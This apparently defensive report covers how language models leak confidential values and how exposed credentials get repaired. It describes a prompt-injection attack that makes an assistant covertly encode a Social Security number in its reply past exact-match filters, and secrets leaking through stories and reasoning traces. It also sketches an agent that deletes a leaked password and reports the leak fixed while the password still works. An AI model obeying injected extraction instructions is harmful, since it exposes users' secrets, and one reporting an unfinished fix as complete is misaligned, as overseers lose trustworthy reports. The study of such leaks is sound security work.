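In the digit and memory tests, the attacker only reads the model's responses to harmless requests. Fairoze and colleagues also tested an active attacker, who uses prompt injection to make the model hide a secret in its answer. The target was a personal assistant whose memory file contained an invented nine-digit US Social Security number. The injected instructions made the assistant encode the digits in an inconspicuous feature of its reply, where the attacker could read them.

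The attack recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials against Claude Opus 4.6 and in 29 of 70 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model revealed the number in about 350 direct requests. These results show that an attacker who controls the form of an answer can extract much more information from it than one who only observes it. They don't show that ordinary answers leak nine-digit numbers, because the models were following an attacker's instructions.

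### Secret words in stories

Many passwords contain words, which a digit decoder can't recover. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) tested whether a secret word affects a story that never mentions it. They gave a model a word such as "violin", told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. The same model, without seeing the original instructions, then read two stories and judged which one was written with that word as the secret. Random guessing would be right half the time.

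The secret word never appeared in any story. But a story written with "violin" as the secret described a slender stringed instrument, and one written with "lighthouse" followed an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Five of the seven models picked the right story well above chance. Holtzman and West then gave the writers a stronger instruction, to avoid any theme, image or wording associated with the secret:

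| Model | Correct when told not to reveal the word | Correct when told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

A score far below 50 per cent is as informative as one far above it. With the stronger instruction, GPT-5.4 chose the wrong story 91 per cent of the time, so an observer who knew this could reverse each choice and be right just as often. The models had avoided the secret so strongly that their stories resembled it less than a story about something else did. Opus 4.6, for example, was told to hide "patience" and wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at more than 90 miles an hour.

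The stronger instruction did make the word harder to guess. With up to 20 guesses and no list of options, a reader found the exact word in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one. That is a real benefit for a password, because an attacker needs the exact word, not just its general theme.

Sonnet 4.6's stories had a gap much like the missing 47. When told to avoid all associations with its secret, the model set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, even though the secrets differed. When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room instead. Holtzman and West note that an observer could identify the secret by elimination. One story wouldn't be enough, since three or four others also lacked a lighthouse, but several stories from the same assistant might be.

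Shorter and more formulaic writing leaked less. Short jokes revealed nothing, largely because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was, and guesses based on most models' five-paragraph essays were near chance. The percentages in the table come from only 15 words, and each model's 420 comparisons reused the same small set of stories, so they are weaker evidence than 420 independent tests. But the effect persisted when Holtzman and West repeated the story test with other words. With 15 randomly chosen nouns, the four models at the top of the table still picked the right story 60 to 70 per cent of the time.

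### Secrets in the reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Some applications show this text to the user, and others store it in logs or return it to the model later in the conversation. A model may keep a secret out of its answer but write it in full in the reasoning.

In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) put a password and some confidential information in the system prompt and told the model to give the information only to users who supplied the password. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never disclosed either one in its answers to users without the password. But the summaries of its reasoning, which developers receive along with the answers, often contained the password. In one example, a user asked for a campfire story and admitted to having forgotten the password. The model politely refused in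 its answer, but its reasoning summary quoted the password.

More recent open models do the same with personal records. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave models the records of three fictional people and told them to show each person only their own. Depending on the model, 3 to 49 per cent of complete replies contained someone else's details in the reasoning but not in the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly improve the results for any model tested.

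In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), Green, Gubri and colleagues told models to replace private details with placeholders while reasoning. Depending on the model, 19 to 78 per cent of the reasoning texts still contained real details. Forcing three of the models to reason longer made their answers more cautious but put more private data in the reasoning.

Other researchers are more hopeful about instructions. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (2026) reports that prompts asking for private reasoning help stronger models, while weaker ones need further training. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) aims to make models better at following instructions about their reasoning. Either approach would still depend on the model's behaviour.

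Checking only the answer can miss a substantial share of leaks. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested agents that combine several tools and found a sensitive conclusion in the reasoning but not in the answer in 440 of 4,000 cases (11 per cent). *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found real credentials in the hidden reasoning from sessions that users had published, including 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. The method stopped working after the researchers reported it to the providers.

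### What an observer needs

Inferring a secret from ordinary answers takes more preparation than finding it in a log. Fairoze and colleagues' attacker has to know how long the secret is and which model the target uses, although a decoder trained on one model sometimes works partly on another. The attack also works only if the developer has told the model which value to protect, because a general instruction to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid.

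Training the decoder takes many answers from the model. For two-digit secrets, the 10,000 requests to Opus 4.6 cost about $134. The digit-by-digit attack on four-digit secrets used 200,000 requests and cost about $5,000. The attacker pays once and can then use the decoder against anyone who relies on the same model. The training requests go through the attacker's own account, so a company monitoring its assistant for suspicious traffic never sees them.

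The digit-by-digit version of the attack sends one request per digit, so four requests may be enough to get a four-digit code. A limit of 20 messages a day would slow down an attacker who has to wear down a refusal, but it would not prevent this attack.

Neither Fairoze and colleagues nor Holtzman and West tested long random keys or whole free-text passwords. A random key of 20 letters and digits has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values, so no observer could find it by looking for a gap in the model's outputs. A decoder might still detect which characters a model avoids, but accuracy had already fallen sharply by eight digits. On this evidence, a short PIN in the context window is much more vulnerable to this kind of attack than an API key. A password such as "sunflower7" falls between the two. If a story hinted at sunflowers, the attacker would still have to guess the exact spelling and the digit.

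### Why an exact-match filter misses this

In the example of the missing 47, the clue is the number's absence, so an output filter that searches for the number finds nothing. Each list is harmless on its own, and only someone who compares many of them can notice that 47 is missing. A story's setting or an answer's length can leak information in the same way.

A filter can itself create a leak when the secret is short. Suppose a model chose two-digit numbers at random and the filter blocked every list that contained 47. The user would see every number except 47, just as if the model had avoided it. This doesn't happen with a long random key, because the model would almost never produce the key by accident.

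Short answers and refusals can also leak information without containing anything a filter could match. Otroshi Shahreza asked Qwen3 32B whether particular people had a mental-health diagnosis on file. With reasoning on, the model refused to answer for 75 per cent of those who had one and for 25 per cent of those who didn't. If half the people on file had a diagnosis, someone the model refused to answer about would have a 75 per cent chance of having one. The identity numbers in the same records leaked much less this way. When asked whether a number ended in a particular digit, the 12 models tested were right between 47 and 60 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing.

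A filter could still catch a password quoted in the reasoning text if it checks that text before anyone sees or stores it. In the Social Security number experiment, Opus 4.6 both encoded the number and wrote it in plain text in 69 of 70 trials, so a filter could have blocked those replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote the number in plain text, so a filter looking for it would have let the encoded replies through.

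The channel is completely closed only if the model's answers follow the same pattern whatever the secret is. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that training could achieve this when the secret comes from a small, known set of values, such as two-digit codes, but they don't know how to do it for arbitrary text. A credential broker avoids the problem by keeping the secret from the model, so the model's answers can't depend on it.

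## Repairing an exposure: when the model proposes the wrong remedy

Suppose the company has no broker yet, and the developer finds the database password in the company's public GitHub project. Claude Code had recorded it in a settings file after a "don't ask again" approval, and someone had published the file with the rest of the code. The developer asks the agent to fix the leak. The agent deletes the line and reports that the leak is fixed, but the database still accepts the password, so anyone who copied it can still log in.

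An agent can easily make this mistake because it can edit the project's files but may not have permission to change a database account, so it fixes the part of the problem it has access to.

### The order of repair

A full repair has five steps:

1. Revoke or rotate the password. An administrator sets a new one, records which connections are open and closes them, because a database normally checks the password only at login. Every copy of the old password then stops working.
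2. Preserve the evidence. The company exports the database's access logs and saves the published file, its history and the agent's transcript. Later clean-up could destroy some of this. The saved copies contain the old password, but it no longer opens anything.
3. Trace the copies and their use. The logs may show whether a stranger logged in before the change, and what else needs repair. An intruder could have created a second account that the new password does nothing to close.
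4. Remove the old value from files, logs and notes. This stops someone from putting it back into use, and stops scanners from reporting it again.
5. Fix the cause. Here, that means keeping the settings file out of the project and moving the new password to a broker.

The administrator should set the new password outside the agent's session. If the developer pastes it into the chat so that the agent can update the configuration, the new password is exposed too, and the company has to change it again.

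GitHub's advice follows the same order. *Removing sensitive data from a repository* makes revoking or rotating the secret the first step and adds that this may be enough on its own. GitHub's guide to security incidents calls revocation the most immediate action and advises saving logs and affected files before any clean-up. It also recommends rotating a credential if there is any possibility it was exposed, even without proof of misuse.

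### When an immediate change would cause an outage

The company's website, the monthly customer count and an undocumented accounting program may also use the old password. If the administrator changes it without warning, all three stop working. GitGuardian therefore advises companies "don't revoke anything just yet" until they have found out what rotation will break.

This conflicts with GitHub's *Organizing remediation efforts for leaked secrets*, which puts revocation before updating the systems that used the old secret. However, it also suggests that companies write a procedure for rotating database credentials without interrupting service.

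One such procedure briefly keeps two accounts active. The administrator creates a new database account with the permissions the programs need and moves the programs to it one by one. The administrator checks the database's logs for programs still using the old account and disables it when there are none. Until then, an attacker can also use the old account, so the administrator should accept its logins only from the company's own servers and set a deadline for disabling it.

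Whether to accept that delay depends on who could have seen the password. If it reached only the model's provider and a transcript on the developer's laptop, a day's delay may be a reasonable risk. Here, the password is on a public page, and GitHub warns that search engines and specialised scanning services index exposed secrets in public projects. A short outage is probably better than leaving customers' records open while the company looks for every program that uses the password.

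### Remedies that leave the old password working

A model could propose any of the following remedies. The evidence that they fail comes from how the systems work and from people's mistakes, so it doesn't show how often models propose them.

Deleting the line changes only the latest version of the file. Git keeps the earlier versions, and a visitor can open them. GitGuardian's count of credentials in Claude Code's settings files, described earlier, included files that developers had since deleted.

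A more thorough agent might rewrite the project's history so that no version contains the password. GitHub warns that the old versions may survive in colleagues' copies, forks, pull requests and cached pages. Chen and colleagues found that the same kind of clean-up failed for agent skills because of forks. A colleague with an old copy can also restore the password by accident when they download the latest changes and upload their own. The rewrite can also make the secret easier to find, because anyone with an old copy can compare the two histories and see what was removed.

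Making the project private keeps new visitors out but doesn't affect existing copies. GitGuardian suggests it as a temporary measure for people who can't revoke a credential.

Encoding the password makes it harder to recognise but doesn't protect it. Base64, for example, has no key, so anyone can reverse it. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites and confirmed 1,748 working credentials for 14 services. About a third of the exposures were in Base64 or another simple encoding. One developer told them that the encoding was mainly meant to stop scanners from flagging the keys, which hides a leak from the people who would repair it. Encryption doesn't protect the password either if the key is stored beside the encrypted value, as Gorijala found in some web applications.

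Keeping the old key as a fallback avoids an outage but leaves the exposure unrepaired. *Source-Known Identifiers* (2026), which describes a system for issuing cryptographically verifiable identifiers, allows old keys as fallbacks after a routine key change. After a compromise, every copy of the system has to stop accepting the old key, because an attacker who has it could keep forging valid identifiers. A staged rotation also accepts both credentials for a while, but the old one stops working on a set date.

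### A variable that ends up in the browser

Developers commonly remove a password from source code by moving it to an environment variable. GitHub recommends this, and models seem to favour it. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns*, Rashidi (2026) asked models with publicly available weights to write programs that load an API key. All 12 programs read the key from an environment variable or a dedicated secret store. This design is sound for a program on the company's own server, but it does not invalidate the old password.

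The same change can publish a password if the code runs in a visitor's browser. A browser can't read the server's variables, so the build tool replaces the variable's name with its value when it turns the source code into files for browsers to download. Every visitor then receives the password, even though the developer's source code contains only the variable's name.

Build tools usually publish only variables whose names begin with a prefix such as `NEXT_PUBLIC_`. One organisation told Demir and colleagues that a plugin had overridden this limit and put all its variables in the published files, including private ones that no browser code used. In the running example, such a plugin could send the database password to every customer, even though the ordering page never needs it. Another organisation had given an internal token a name beginning with "PUBLIC", so the build tool published it.

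A search of the source code can miss these leaks. Of the exposures that Demir and colleagues found in JavaScript files, 62 per cent were in bundles, the combined files that build tools produce.

Gorijala lists insertion at build time as one of five ways a credential can reach users without appearing in the application's own repository. The others include settings the page fetches after it loads and third-party scripts. Each of the 113 exposed applications in that study had passed the organisation's checks before release. In 63 of them, one file held everything an attacker needed to log in as the application. During one authorised test, the tester used credentials from such a file to retrieve users' profile data, and found a function for resetting passwords before stopping to report the problem.

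These applications all belonged to one organisation, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere. The repair for each application is to rotate the credential and keep the new one on a server that makes the request for the browser, much as a broker does for an agent.

### How well models repair leaks

No known study directly tests how often current models recommend revoking an exposed credential rather than only deleting it. Models sometimes give the right advice. In the cases described earlier, Claude told Malik to revoke a pasted key, and the assistant that NordLayer monitored recommended replacing the credentials it had leaked. Two cases can't establish a rate, and the closest experiments test whether models can repair code.

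Rashidi gave models 21 short programs, each with a well-known flaw, and asked them to fix the flaw and return the corrected code. A repair counted as successful if the insecure pattern was gone and the expected secure one was present. By that measure, 77 per cent of 131 repairs succeeded. In another 16 per cent, the model removed the insecure code without adding the protection that should have replaced it, so a scanner looking only for the original flaw would have passed the result.

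The models fixed 10 of 11 hardcoded credentials, but the scoring covered only the code, so a repair could count as successful while the old key still worked. The instruction also gave the models little reason to mention revocation. These results show that models can remove a key from a program, but repairing a leak also requires revoking the key.

*SIExBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used harder examples, drawn from 161 flaws in 64 popular open-source projects. Each flaw had exposed sensitive information to someone who shouldn't have seen it, and 70 involved credentials. In one, a database tool printed its connection password in error messages and logs. The models received the project's code and the original bug report, and had to write a patch. A patch succeeded only if tests showed that it stopped the leak and didn't break anything that had worked before.

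The researchers paired each of six repair systems, including OpenAI's Codex, with each of three models. The best combination fixed 39.1 per cent of the flaws, and all 18 combinations failed on 40.4 per cent. The average success rate for flaws involving credentials was 32.8 per cent.

In 62.1 per cent of the failures that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the model produced a working patch that left the information exposed. Some patches changed code unrelated to the leak. Others masked a value in one place but missed it deeper in the same data, or masked it in a way that someone could reverse. A developer who checked only that the program still ran would have accepted many of these patches.

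The models were DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, chosen partly for their low cost. The researchers also tried four newer models with one of the repair systems, and the best fixed 40.4 per cent. More capable models might do better. The benchmark tests only whether a model can stop the next leak, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, a patch can't take back information that someone has already seen.

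### What people remove and what they revoke

The best evidence about incomplete repairs comes from repairs made by people. Demir and colleagues confirmed that the credentials worked, then emailed the affected organisations to recommend both removing and revoking them. They checked the websites and the credentials daily for the next two weeks, and once more on day 172.

| | Before the emails | Day 14 | Day 172 |
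|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials still visible on websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Credentials that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

In two weeks, the number of visible credentials fell by 50 per cent, but the number of working ones fell by only 26 per cent. The two counts started from different totals, probably because three services blocked the researchers' attempts to test keys. More than half of the researchers' warning emails bounced, but that doesn't explain why removal was so much more common than revocation, because an organisation that never received the warning would have had no reason to do either.

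Demir and colleagues suggest that some organisations thought removal was enough, while others used the same credential for several purposes and found it expensive to replace. Some of the credentials may also have been meant for public use. Revocation varied by service. Owners revoked 122 Amazon Web Services credentials, or 55 per cent, but only one Telegram credential.

By day 172, the number of visible credentials had risen again to 1,019. Demir and colleagues think that developers republished them by accident, for example by releasing old code, though they didn't establish this. If so, it is another reason to revoke a key before removing it from a website, since a revoked key is harmless if it reappears.

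GitGuardian reported that more than 64 per cent of the leaked credentials that were valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. That figure excludes credentials that their owners revoked before GitGuardian could confirm them, so it describes the leaks that nobody dealt with quickly.

### Checking a proposed remedy

When an agent reports that it has repaired a leak, the developer needs evidence from outside the conversation. As a general rule for working with agents, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) recommends trusting observed evidence rather than the agent's closing statement. This matters especially when repairing a leak, because the most dangerous mistake causes no visible failure. If the agent writes a new password into the configuration file but nobody changes it in the database, the program stops working and someone notices. But if the agent sets up a new account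 and leaves the old one open, the program keeps working while the leaked credentials remain valid.

The most direct check is to try the old password on the database, then the new one from the same machine. The old password should fail and the new one should work. Without trying the new password, the developer can't tell whether the old one was revoked or the connection was blocked, a problem Demir and colleagues had with three services. The developer should repeat the check on backup and test copies of the database, since each may keep its own list of passwords.

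The check for an API key should use a request that changes nothing. Demir and colleagues tested Amazon keys with a request that returns only the identity of the account. They sent each key only to the service that had issued it, because testing a key on an unrelated website would leak it again.

The access logs can show whether anyone used the password between its publication and its revocation. The developer should look for logins from unfamiliar addresses, at odd hours or followed by unusually large queries, and for accounts that nobody recognises. Finding nothing suspicious is reassuring only if the logs cover the whole period. The credentials that Demir and colleagues traced had been public for an average of 12 months, and a company may not keep its logs that long.

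The developer can then search for the old password in every version of the project, its forks, pull requests and job logs, and in the agent's transcripts and memory files. An exact search will miss encoded copies, just as an exact-match output filter does. If the project produces a website, the search should include the files a visitor's browser downloads, because they may contain the password even if the source code doesn't.

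A claim that the exposed credential was harmless also needs checking. Nine organisations told Demir and colleagues that their keys were safe to publish, for example because the keys could only read data, but several did not know what their keys allowed. In another case, a developer of software for radio transmitters, used in drones and toys, said that an exposed GitHub credential could only read public projects. The developer then checked, found that it had full access, and revoked it.

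A model can help with much of this work. It can search the code for programs that use the old password, draft an order for moving them, and flag unusual log entries for someone to examine. If it misses a program, logins to the old account will probably show the omission before the administrator closes the account.

None of that helps until someone with the right permissions revokes the credential. For some credentials, ordinary software can do this before anyone reads the model's advice. GitHub lets anyone who has the full text of certain access tokens revoke them through its API, so a scanner could revoke one as soon as it found it. A database password has no such service unless the company builds one. In the example, the developer has to take the agent's advice to an administrator, and the old password works until the administrator acts on it.
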